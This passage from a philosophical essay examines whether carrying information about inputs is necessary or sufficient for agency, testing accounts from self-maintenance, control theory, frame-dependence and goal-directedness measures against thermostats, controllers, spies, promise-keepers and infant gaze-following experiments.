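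| System | Mutual information | Survival rate | Survival rate after scrambling | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Ordinary thermostat | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Thermostat that heats its own battery | 1 bit | 100% per night | 75% per night | 1 bit |

By this measure, the cabin's thermostat is an agent to a small extent. It also comes surprisingly close to the full definition in Barandiaran and colleagues' *Defining Agency*. They define an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. In the cabin, the battery powers the switch, the switch controls the heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmth keeps the battery working. In a hard winter, the loop would stop if any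 of these processes did.

A footnote to the definition offers a way to exclude this case. It says that regulation must come from the system as a whole, because a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts on the system like an outside constraint. The thermostat's strip and switch are such a part. The thermostat protects its battery only because somebody chose a suitable setting. If the owner turned the dial down to −20°C, it would let the battery freeze.

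This is a good reason to doubt that the thermostat acts for its own sake, but it may exclude too much. Many reflexes also work fairly independently of the rest of the body, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open. Engineers could also weaken the objection by making the thermostat raise its set-point when its battery's voltage dropped, so that its regulation depended on the state of the battery it needed to protect.

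It seems odd that the battery's location should affect whether the thermostat is an agent. If the owner moved the battery to a heated garage, the thermostat would respond to the room exactly as before, but its continued existence would no longer depend on what it did. A defender of the view can accept this, because the view concerns what an action is for, and moving the battery changes that. But the battery's location is unlikely to persuade someone who doubted that the original thermostat was an agent.

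### Ends other than survival

People often act for reasons that have nothing to do with staying alive. Someone might do a crossword, or drown trying to save a stranger. If these are actions, why must an agent act for its own continued existence?

Barandiaran and colleagues worry that without self-maintenance, the norm would belong to an observer, as a thermostat's does. However, they don't require the norm to concern biological survival. Metabolism is their clearest example of self-maintenance, but habits and social ways of life can also sustain themselves, and an agent may act to preserve one of these.

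This allows for a smoker whose habit persists at the body's expense, and perhaps for the rescuer, who may be upholding a commitment to other people. But it makes the view harder to test, because almost any goal that someone pursues consistently could be part of a self-sustaining pattern. A person who gives up smoking is trying to end such a pattern. We could say that quitting preserves a different one, such as the person's idea of themselves, but then it is unclear what behaviour would count against the view.

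Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply instead that a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else, so a viability function captures something that almost all goals have in common. This explains why survival is useful to measure, but not why other goals don't count. Under their measure, the crossword solver's vocabulary would be meaningless if it never affected the solver's survival. The rescuer's knowledge of where the stranger was would count as meaningful but have a negative value, which is how the theory identifies mistakes, even though that knowledge was exactly right.

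Self-maintenance is therefore more convincing as an account of how the simplest agents came to have goals than as a condition on every action. It explains why food is good for a bacterium without appealing to anyone's purposes. But once an agent can form other goals, it may pursue them even if doing so kills it.

### Eight criteria for agent causation

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask when it is right to say that an organism itself caused something, rather than just its surroundings or one of its parts. They propose eight criteria and consider each one necessary and a matter of degree. The table applies them to a bacterium and a basic thermostat.

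| Criterion | Bacterium | Basic thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy (staying out of balance with the surroundings) | Does work behind a membrane | Relies on its sensor matching the air's temperature |
| Persistence | Keeps its organisation while replacing its material | Lasts passively, as a rock does |
| Endogenous activity | Is constantly active inside | Switches only when the temperature changes |
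| Holistic integration | Combines many signals with its metabolic state | Depends on one strip and one switch |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple realisability | Yes | Yes |
| Historicity | Reflects what helped its ancestors to persist | Reflects what its makers wanted |
| Agent-level normativity | Food is good for the whole cell | No temperature in the room's usual range is good or bad for it |

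The thermostat meets two of the criteria fairly easily. The first is low-level indeterminacy, which means that the exact state of a system's smallest parts doesn't fully determine what happens next. Potter and Mitchell take quantum physics to show that this is true of all physical systems, and they don't think it is sufficient for agency. The second is multiple realisability, which means that different arrangements of the parts can have the same effect. A neuron, for instance, may fire whenever it receives enough signals in a short time, whatever their exact timing. A thermostat's switch likewise closes below the set-point, whatever the individual molecules in the strip are doing.

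Integration is a more useful test. Textbooks describe a simple chain in *E. coli* from receptor to flagellum, the rotating tail that drives the cell. Potter and Mitchell argue that this chain looks self-contained mainly because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant. In a free-living bacterium, metabolism, acidity and temperature all influence how the cell responds. This supports the requirement that regulation come from the whole system, but a thermostat could also combine several readings, so the difference is one of degree.

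Potter and Mitchell base meaning on history. Food means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors did better by moving towards it. Their account handles some fatal actions well. A salmon may die after swimming upstream to spawn, but its ancestors left offspring by doing the same. But a newly formed duplicate of a bacterium would have no such history, a problem that Dretske's learning requirement also faced. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends only on how the system behaves from now on, so the duplicate would have meaningful information immediately.

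*Making meaning matter with irruption theory* (Froese, Karelin and Ikegami) raises a problem for accounts that explain goals through a system's organisation. If the organisation is enough to cause the behaviour, the goals seem to have no effect of their own.

### Self-maintenance without sensing

The cabin's thermostat protects its battery, but it can't make a new strip or switch. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set the stricter standard that a system must produce and maintain what makes its own activity possible. They point out that people specify a thermostat's sensor, controls and criterion of success, whereas an organism has to build and maintain its means of sensing and acting. They don't restrict agency to living things, so an artificial system that did the same could also qualify.

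One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, is the share of a system's sensing and control parts that the system itself produces or maintains, weighted by their importance. An ordinary thermostat and the one in the cabin both score 0. A robot that could replace one of two equally important parts would score 0.5. The index distinguishes organisms from appliances, but its connection to agency is less clear. A cochlear implant would lower its user's score because other people made it, yet turning towards a voice is as much an action for that person as for anyone else.

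López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a measure that resembles the two-way information test. It averages how much information sensing gives about later action and how much action gives about later sensing, after allowing for the system's internal state and viability. They say that a high score isn't sufficient for agency, because engineered control systems can have one. They propose their measures for future experiments and don't report results from them.

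López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory also separates agency from self-maintenance. It starts with a diagram of a cell in which arrows show how the cell makes its parts and how those parts assemble into the machinery that makes more of them. Two more arrows represent sensing, which turns an external signal into an internal one, and the response to that internal signal. If we delete these two arrows, the rest still describes a system that produces everything it needs to keep producing itself. They call this system autonomous, but not an agent, because it can't adjust how it interacts with its environment in response to what it senses.

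A thermostat has the opposite deficiency, since it senses and responds but doesn't produce itself. On this theory, an agent must produce itself, sense and respond, and have a basic form of anticipation, in which its own organisation guides its present behaviour according to what may happen later. A bacterium that swims towards food before its supply runs short may be a simple example. So on this theory, positive mutual information between input and output isn't enough for agency, though sensing is still necessary.

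## Whether an agent must carry information about its inputs at all

Many people who think responsiveness isn't enough for agency still think it's necessary. Abel and colleagues suggest that a machine whose inputs can't influence its outputs probably lacks agency altogether. Only an unresponsive agent could refute this claim, so the thermostat, which is responsive, can't test it.

### The value of a bit to a controller

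The best argument that an agent must carry information about its inputs comes from control theory. Controlling something involves making its state more predictable, and *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a limit on how far a controller can do this without information about the state.

Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, C the controller's action and X′ the state afterwards. The reduction in disorder is H(X) − H(X′). A blind controller chooses its action independently of X, so I(X;C) = 0. Let B be the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the same set of actions, whatever the starting probabilities. Then every controller obeys

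H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

Each bit of information about the state therefore buys at most one bit of extra order.

Touchette and Lloyd give a simple proof in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Whenever the controller takes a particular action c, it does exactly what a blind controller that always took c would do, so across those occasions it reduces the entropy by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Since H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), the total reduction is at most H(X) − H(X|C) + B, which is I(X;C) + B. B has to allow for any starting probabilities because the states in which a controller takes c may be quite unlike the states it meets overall.

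In their simplest example, the state is 0 or 1 and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, whatever the starting probabilities, because flipping the state only swaps them, so B is 0. Now suppose the two states are equally likely, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. A controller that observes the state and flips only the 1s always ends with a 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy and needs 1 bit of information. If its sensor errs 10% of the time, it has 0.531 bits of information, the final state is 1 in 10% of cases, and the entropy falls by 0.531 bits.

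A controller's action can also carry information about the state without reducing uncertainty about it. Suppose the state is 1 only 10% of the time and the sensor still errs 10% of the time. The action carries 0.211 bits about the state, but the final state is still 1 10% of the time, as if the controller had done nothing. When the only actions are leaving and flipping, the reduction in the state's entropy is I(X;C) − I(X′;C). Here both terms are 0.211 bits, so the reduction is zero, and the action carries as much information about the final state as about the initial one.

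The bound requires a controller to have information about the state only if actions chosen without that information are not enough. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller wouldn't need information if it could use actions that merge several states into one. For example, a blind controller could remove the whole bit with an action that sets the state to 0 whatever it was before. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the example of a nail, which can hold something still whatever pushes against it.

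Agents also don't always try to reduce disorder. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards is trying to increase it. So the bound shows that information is necessary for one kind of success, but this would make it necessary for agency only if every agent had to succeed in that way.

### Information in a controller's design

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming any probabilities for the weather or other disturbances. Ruffini uses algorithmic information, which measures a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, written K. The world W and the regulator R are themselves programs. The information they share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

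M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

A regulator's success can be measured by running the world with the regulator on and then with it off, and recording the same output each time. The gap, Δ, is how many bits shorter the record's shortest description is with the regulator on. Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, and proves that the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits of information the two share. Ruffini concludes that successful regulation makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

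This conclusion is too strong for thermostats. A regulator can't share more information with the world than its own program contains. Suppose a thermostat's rule takes 200 bits to describe, and an hourly record shows whether the room is comfortable. With the heating off, the record follows the weather and might take 5,000 bits to describe. With the thermostat on, the record is nearly all "yes" and might take 50. The gap is 4,950 bits, but the thermostat and the world share at most 200. Ruffini's bound makes each such pair improbable, but many weather histories would produce such a gap, and their small probabilities can add up.

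The result also applies to regulators that sense nothing. Someone who knew the local climate could build that knowledge into a timer, which would then carry information about the world without responding to it.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this second kind of information in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and treat every possible rule for how actions change the state as equally likely. They prove that, for any goal that doesn't value all outcomes equally, an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. It is still 20 bits if the optimal policy takes the same action in all ten states, although that action carries no information about which state the environment is in.

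A system can therefore reflect a great deal about how its surroundings work even if its outputs carry no information about what is happening now. Neither result shows that an agent must be responsive.

### A hidden bit

The exclusive-or operation, which can hide a perfectly systematic response, flips a bit or leaves it alone depending on a second bit. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

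Suppose a spy watches a harbour and signals every night whether the fleet has sailed. The spy and headquarters share a secret list of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If tonight's bit is 0, the spy sends 1 for "sailed" and 0 for "still here". If it is 1, the spy swaps the two signals. Whatever the fleet does, the signal is 1 half the time, so it has zero mutual information with the fleet's movements. Yet on any given night, the spy would have sent the opposite signal if the fleet had done otherwise. Controlling the input wouldn't reveal this dependence, because an admiral who moved the fleet by coin toss would still find 0 bits of mutual information between its movements and the signal.

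The stair lights described earlier work the same way, except that their second bit comes from another switch instead of from the agent. The obvious fix is to take the agent's secret bit into account, since someone who knows it gets 1 bit from each signal.

Sometimes a longer record is enough to show that the signals depend on the fleet. Suppose a careless spy uses the same secret bit every night, and the fleet is equally likely to be in port or at sea each night, independently of other nights. Each signal alone still carries 0 bits about the fleet. But anyone who learns where the fleet was on the first night can work out the secret bit from that night's signal, and then predict every later signal from the fleet's location. The spy's plasticity, which measures the influence of observations on actions over a whole history, is 0 on the first night and 1 bit on every later night.

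A spy who uses a new bit each night always has zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues' framework can't distinguish this spy from someone who tosses a coin, because their actions have the same probabilities.

### Surroundings that never vary

A system whose input never changes, such as a thermostat in a permanently cold room, has zero mutual information between its input and output. But a person floating in a dark, silent tank, whose input also barely changes, can still decide to hum a tune.

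The thermostat would have zero plasticity in a room without noise, and Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. This holds even if the agent's observations change all the time. For example, someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle looks at the tiles before every move. But if the starting position is fixed, the past moves determine where every tile is, so learning what the solver saw doesn't help someone who already knows those moves predict the next one.

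Abel and colleagues admit that this may seem puzzling. They reply that a deterministic environment couldn't have unfolded differently, so it gives the agent no alternatives to respond to. They also suggest measuring how observations influence an agent's beliefs or memories instead of its actions. An agent that can remember only its last five observations may be unable to work out what comes next, so the environment may appear random to it.

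Their first reply explains well why the number is zero, but it also shows why agency shouldn't require a positive number. The solver would have made different moves if the tiles had started elsewhere. Potential plasticity, the maximum over a set of environments, captures this if some of those environments have random starting positions.

Maximum empowerment is a poor test of agency because it does not depend on the heater's own rule. Potential plasticity avoids that problem because it keeps the agent's rule fixed and varies the environment. It still excludes the heater on a timer, which has zero plasticity in every environment.

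However, whether something meets this condition depends on which environments we consider. A real timer would stop working in a room at 500°C, so its output depends on the temperature if we include such rooms. Nearly every physical thing responds to something. A necessary condition doesn't have to exclude every non-agent, but this one excludes very little unless we restrict the environments.

### Keeping a promise

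Suppose someone promises to visit a friend in hospital every evening, and does so in all weathers, even when tired or invited to a party. If the only possible outputs are "visits" and "doesn't visit", the output never varies, so it has zero mutual information with anything. The same is true of a heater that is stuck on. But keeping a promise despite temptation seems a particularly clear case of agency.

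One reply is that the visitor is at least potentially responsive, because the visits would stop if the friend recovered or asked to be left alone. If nothing would make a difference, not even the friend's pleas to stay away, the visits begin to look like a compulsion. This reply is persuasive for ordinary promises, though someone who takes an unconditional vow might disagree. A defender of the requirement could then include the vow itself in the history, since it was presumably a response to something.

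The visitor's behaviour also varies a good deal when we describe it in more detail. The visitor takes the bus if the car breaks down and walks if the bus is late, and these changes keep the visits constant.

### A controller whose input and output are uncorrelated

Control systems keep a result constant in the same way, which makes their statistics misleading. Kennaway demonstrates this with an integrating controller:

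dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

We can read the equations as a simplified heating system. R is the set-point, P is the temperature at the sensor, O is the heating's contribution to that temperature, and D is the contribution of everything else, such as the weather. The controller increases its output while the room is too cold and decreases it while the room is too warm, at a rate proportional to the error. It has no sensor for D.

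Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with R fixed at 0 and k at 100. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second, while the controller adjusted in about a hundredth of a second.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensed value (P) and output (O) | Yes | 0.002 |
| Sensed value (P) and disturbance (D) | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output (O) and disturbance (D) | No | −0.999 |

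Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these simulations, so the controller's output had no detectable correlation with the only variable the controller sensed. The output was almost perfectly correlated with the disturbance, which the controller didn't sense, because canceling the disturbance requires a nearly equal and opposite output.

The first follows because, with R at 0, the sensed value is proportional to the rate at which the output changes. The average of O × dO/dt over a period is half the change in O² divided by the length of the period. This average is zero if the output ends where it began, and close to zero over a long run if the output stays within limits. The output at any given level is rising about as often as it is falling, so its level doesn't indicate whether the room is too cold or too warm.

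Kennaway contrasts the controller with a ball in a bowl. If something pushes the ball slowly sideways, its position and the force that pulls it back are both proportional to the push. Comparing input and output at the same moment would show a strong relationship for the ball and none for the controller.

Zero correlation doesn't always mean zero mutual information, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage is an ellipse. The correlation is zero, but knowing the voltage narrows the current to two possible values.

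Zero correlation does imply zero mutual information if both variables have only two values, or if they are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. For jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ,

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Kennaway's disturbance is smoothed random noise of this kind, and the controller's equations are linear, so the formula applies. Once the system has settled into its usual pattern, the sensed value and the output at any single moment share 0 bits of information. So if "input" and "output" mean values at the same moment, this controller isn't responsive, even though it works very well.

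The thermostat does carry information about its surroundings, though. The formula gives about 4.5 bits between the output and the disturbance. The sensed value also varied 23.2 times less than the disturbance, which is a reduction in entropy of log₂ 23.2, or about 4.5 bits. Heating shifts the temperature, and a shift alone doesn't change entropy, just as flipping a bit doesn't. The reduction is therefore the information the output carries about the disturbance, minus the information it shares with the sensed value. Touchette and Lloyd prove that a controller with actions like these makes full use of its information exactly when that shared information is zero. The lack of mutual information between sensed value and output thus explains why the two figures match, and is a sign of efficient control.

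An observer can also see the response in a record over time. The next output is the present output plus an amount proportional to the present error, so an observer who knows both can calculate it. Past outputs alone leave some uncertainty about the next output if the disturbance is at all unpredictable, so the controller has positive plasticity. But the readings have to be frequent. Kennaway shows that if an observer samples a randomly varying voltage and the resulting current too slowly, even a long record contains almost no mutual information between them.

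Kennaway's point doesn't apply to every controller. If a heater has a fixed set-point and its output is proportional to the current error, that output correlates perfectly with the sensor reading. The basic on/off thermostat responds directly to the current temperature.

### Estimating a value of zero

Whether mutual information is exactly zero is also hard to establish from data. The usual method is to count how often each pair of values occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. The result can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance variation in the sample can only push the estimate above it. For two independent binary variables, the average overestimate is about 1/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of samples, or about 0.007 bits with 100 samples.

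A heater controlled by coin tosses would therefore seem slightly responsive after 100 readings. Its estimated mutual information would typically be higher than the nearly random switch's true value of 0.0003 bits. The bias falls to that level only after about 2,500 readings. One safeguard is to pair the inputs and outputs at random many times and check whether the original estimate is unusually high compared with the estimates from the random pairings.

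This works only if the readings are independent. Kennaway's simulations had a million time steps, but the signals changed slowly, so neighbouring values were nearly the same. Correlations between unrelated signals had a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.001 for a million independent readings. The run was therefore only about as informative as 1,900 independent readings.

### Which requirement survives

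The table shows whether each system counts as responsive at a single moment, over the histories it actually meets, and over the histories it could meet in other environments.

| System | At one moment | Over actual histories | Over possible histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on a timer | Yes, to the outdoor temperature | No | No |
| Integrating controller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spy who reuses a secret bit | No | Yes | Yes |
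| Spy with a new secret bit each night | No | No | Only if we take the bit into account |
| Person in an unvarying tank | No | No | Yes |
| Visitor who keeps a promise | No | No | Yes, if anything would stop the visits |

The momentary requirement is clearly false, and it also wrongly counts the timer as responding to its input. A requirement based on actual histories gives the right result for the timer and the controller, but it still excludes people who act in unchanging surroundings or keep their promises. The most defensible requirement is that, with the agent's hidden state held fixed, some possible history of inputs would have led to a different output or to different output probabilities. An agent can meet this requirement even if its actual inputs and outputs have zero mutual information throughout its life.

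Even the requirement that an agent carry some information about its inputs may be too strong. Suppose someone loses every sense but can still decide to tap a finger. No present input could affect the tap, but on the standard account it is still an action if the right belief and desire cause it in the right way. A defender of the requirement can reply that the person's beliefs and desires depend on what they sensed earlier in life, so inputs over a long enough history still affect the tap. That reply wouldn't help with a being that had never sensed anything, but it is hard to say what such a being's beliefs would be about.

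## Whether agency depends on the observer, and how much the thermostat case proves

The argument against the information criterion depends on the premise that a thermostat is not an agent. People who accept this premise disagree about what the thermostat lacks, and most of their accounts imply that some slightly more elaborate thermostat is an agent. This may be because the question of whether a thermostat is an agent has no answer until someone decides how to judge it.

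### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend the view that agency depends on the observer. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system doesn't settle. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

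An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the choice of boundary. When someone uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. We can likewise draw a thermostat's boundary to include the heater or leave it out.

A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But to decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer needs a set of causal variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure for finding agents gives different answers for different choices of variables. For example, leaving out a thermostat's designers can change the result.

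Goals are even easier to attribute. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. We can say that this is its goal, and everything it does will be consistent with that. We can also say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a principle for picking out meaningful goals, such as preferring simple ones or ones that help to predict behaviour.

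The last choice is what counts as adapting. A system with a fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs, so it is adaptive if any such change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

| Choice | A frame in which a working thermostat is an agent | A frame in which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, switch and heater | Sensor, switch and heater |
| Causal variables | Leave out the designers | Include the designers' decisions |
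| Meaningful goals | Any goal that predicts behaviour well | Only goals whose failure harms the system |
| Meaningful change | Any change in output | Only a change of rule |

On the looser reading of adaptation, a system is adaptive if its inputs influence its outputs, which is nearly the same as being responsive. The information criterion therefore uses the loosest version of the fourth condition, adaptation, and drops the other three. The broken thermostat fails even this version if its output never changes. So agency can depend on the frame without everything being an agent in some frame.

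Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of reference frames and a formal proof to future work. Their four claims differ in strength. The claim about boundaries is partly about which system we are discussing. A car weighs more with its trailer than without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. They accept that the boundary condition may seem different from the others, and reply that their case doesn't rest on it alone.

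The examples about goals show that behaviour is consistent with many goals, but there could still be a fact about which goal a system has. Someone who walks to the station may want to catch a train or get some exercise. A person watching can't tell which, but the walker may well have only one of these aims. The disagreement is about whether there is any comparable fact about a thermostat.

The existence of several frames also doesn't imply that the choice between them is arbitrary. Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, would prefer a frame that follows a cell's membrane to one that cuts the cell in half, because the cell builds the membrane itself. Abel and colleagues admit it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

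### Whether a relative quantity can be objective

Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so agency would not be an objective feature of anything. This would be a serious problem for them, because they want to detect the conditions for agency by measurement.

One reply is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. Someone walking forward on a train might move at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Kagan and colleagues may need this reply themselves, since how they would classify a learning thermostat depends on how we describe its rule.

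The comparison with speed is imperfect because two people who disagree about which goals are meaningful have no formula for converting one view into the other, as physicists do for speeds in different frames.

There is, however, at least one working measure of this relative kind. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much it helps to predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. An observer first chooses which variable counts as the decision and which goal to test. For each level of success at that goal, the method finds the most random way of behaving that would achieve it. This avoids assuming that only perfect performers have goals. The score is the improvement that the best of these predictions offers over guessing every option with equal probability:

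score = average of [log₂ π(D|S) − log₂(1/n)]

Here S is the situation, D is the decision, π is the best-predicting rule and n is the number of options. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. It scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, 0.69 nats (1 bit) if it always does, and zero if it moves at random.

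We can apply the same method to the heaters from the first section, in a room that is cold half the time.

| Switch | I(Input; Output) | Score for the goal "heat the room only when it is cold" | Score for the goal "keep the heater on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Somewhat faulty | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Random, like a coin toss | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
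| Stuck on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Reversed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The stuck heater here corresponds to the broken thermostat. It gets the highest possible score for one goal and zero for the other, while the perfect thermostat gets the reverse. These scores are objective in the way speeds are, since anyone who tests the same goal gets the same number. But they don't show whether "keep the heater on" is a goal worth attributing to a stuck heater.

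For the first goal, the scores equal the mutual information, even for the reversed switch, because MacDermott and colleagues consider a system that always frustrates a goal just as goal-directed as one that always achieves it. They mention that one could instead give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. The reversed switch would then score −1 bit, so the score would distinguish it from the perfect one, which mutual information can't do.

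McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system by an environment it "believes" it is in and an event it is trying to bring about. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the event the highest possible chance of happening at least once. They prove that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. This confirms how easy it is to find some goal. They also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal one under some description exactly when the system is deterministic. A perfect thermostat and a heater that is stuck on are both deterministic, so both meet this standard.

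### Comparing agents with devices

Perhaps a goal should be attributed to a system only if it predicts the system's behaviour better than a mechanical description does. This idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns it into a calculation. The paper describes a device by a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error.

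An observer starts with a range of possible rules and a range of possible goals, and gives each a weight. Averaging over all the rules gives the probability that a device would have produced the observed behaviour. Averaging over all the goals gives the corresponding probability for an agent. If the observer initially thinks that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

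Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

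| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". One could say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. But it is clearly classed as a device, because "turn right at a wall" predicts its path much better than any of the goals. The result for random movement is much less decisive, with a 92% probability of "device".

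In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If the observer allows agents to change their goals, the agent's figure is 30.30 and the device's is 64.49. If the observer assumes that goals are permanent, the agent's figure for the same path rises to 92.14 and the triangle looks like a device.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the descriptions "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the set-point" are about equally simple. To apply their formula, suppose the possible rules are to heat only when it is cold, heat only when it is warm, always heat, and never heat. Suppose the possible goals are to stay near the set-point, get away from it, be as hot as possible, and be as cold as possible. Pursuing each goal leads to the same behavior as following the corresponding rule. If we give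 all eight equal weight and the same allowance for error, the rules and the goals always predict equally well, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at 50% however long we watch.

Small changes to the method break the tie. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues let a device have a different error rate in each situation, while an agent has one error rate overall. Describing the thermostat as a device then means estimating two error rates, one for cold rooms and one for warm rooms. After ten cold and ten warm readings without a mistake, the probability that the thermostat is an agent rises to 74%.

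But this comparison doesn't penalise the agent description for the planning needed to find the best action. That description also includes the knowledge that heaters warm rooms, which a mechanical rule can leave out. For one version of their method, Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily. Each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its initial weight, while each extra bit for a goal divides its weight by four. If the thermostat's rule and goal each take 10 bits to describe, their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of a device. Further readings don't change these odds, because both descriptions make the same predictions.

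| Set-up | Probability that the thermostat is an agent |
|---|---|
| Four rules and four goals, treated alike | 50% |
| Separate error rates for devices, after 20 readings | 74% |
| Heavier penalty for goals, with 10-bit descriptions | 0.1% |

In the last set-up, an agent description is penalized for its extra machinery. A simple thermostat tends to be classified as a device there, because its rule is already so short that mentioning a goal doesn't shorten the description. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described by its goal, even with the heavier penalty. A mechanical description would need a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

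Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows and assumes. Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. If a system only makes one choice between two options, a description of a goal can't be much shorter than a description of what the system does. The method also uses only actual behaviour, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour matches a goal only by accident, like the rock that fits a pipe.

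### Why responding looks like acting

Neither method measures how people decide whether something is an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing their method with human judgements. Experiments with infants give some evidence about which cues matter.

In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) seated 83 twelve-month-olds opposite either an adult stranger or a dog-sized object covered in brown fur. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others. For a minute, it either beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved, or beeped and flashed regardless of what the infant did. It then turned 45 degrees towards one of two targets.

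The experimenters matched each infant who met an unresponsive object with one who had met a responsive object, so that both saw the same amount of beeping and flashing and only the timing differed. On average, the responsive object reacted within a second to 90% of an infant's behaviours, while the unresponsive one happened to beep or flash within a second of 14% of them. The comparison therefore comes close to separating the effect of responsiveness from that of activity.

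Each infant saw four turns. The score is the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the other direction, averaged over the 80 infants in the final analysis.

| What the infant faced | Average score | Did infants follow the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 | Yes |
| Object with a face, responsive | 1.54 | Yes |
| Object without a face, responsive | 1.35 | Yes |
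| Object with a face, unresponsive | 1.18 | Yes |
| Object without a face, unresponsive | −0.46 | No |

Infants followed the "gaze" of a furry lump if it had a face or had been responsive for a minute, and combining the two made no clear difference. Johnson and colleagues thought infants were probably reacting to signs of a mind, but said their results did not settle what infants represent when they follow a gaze.

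Later researchers repeated the basic result with other objects. *Infants’ Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce* (Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten-month-olds followed the turn of an unfamiliar robot if it had responded to their movements and sounds, but not if it had beeped and flashed independently of them.

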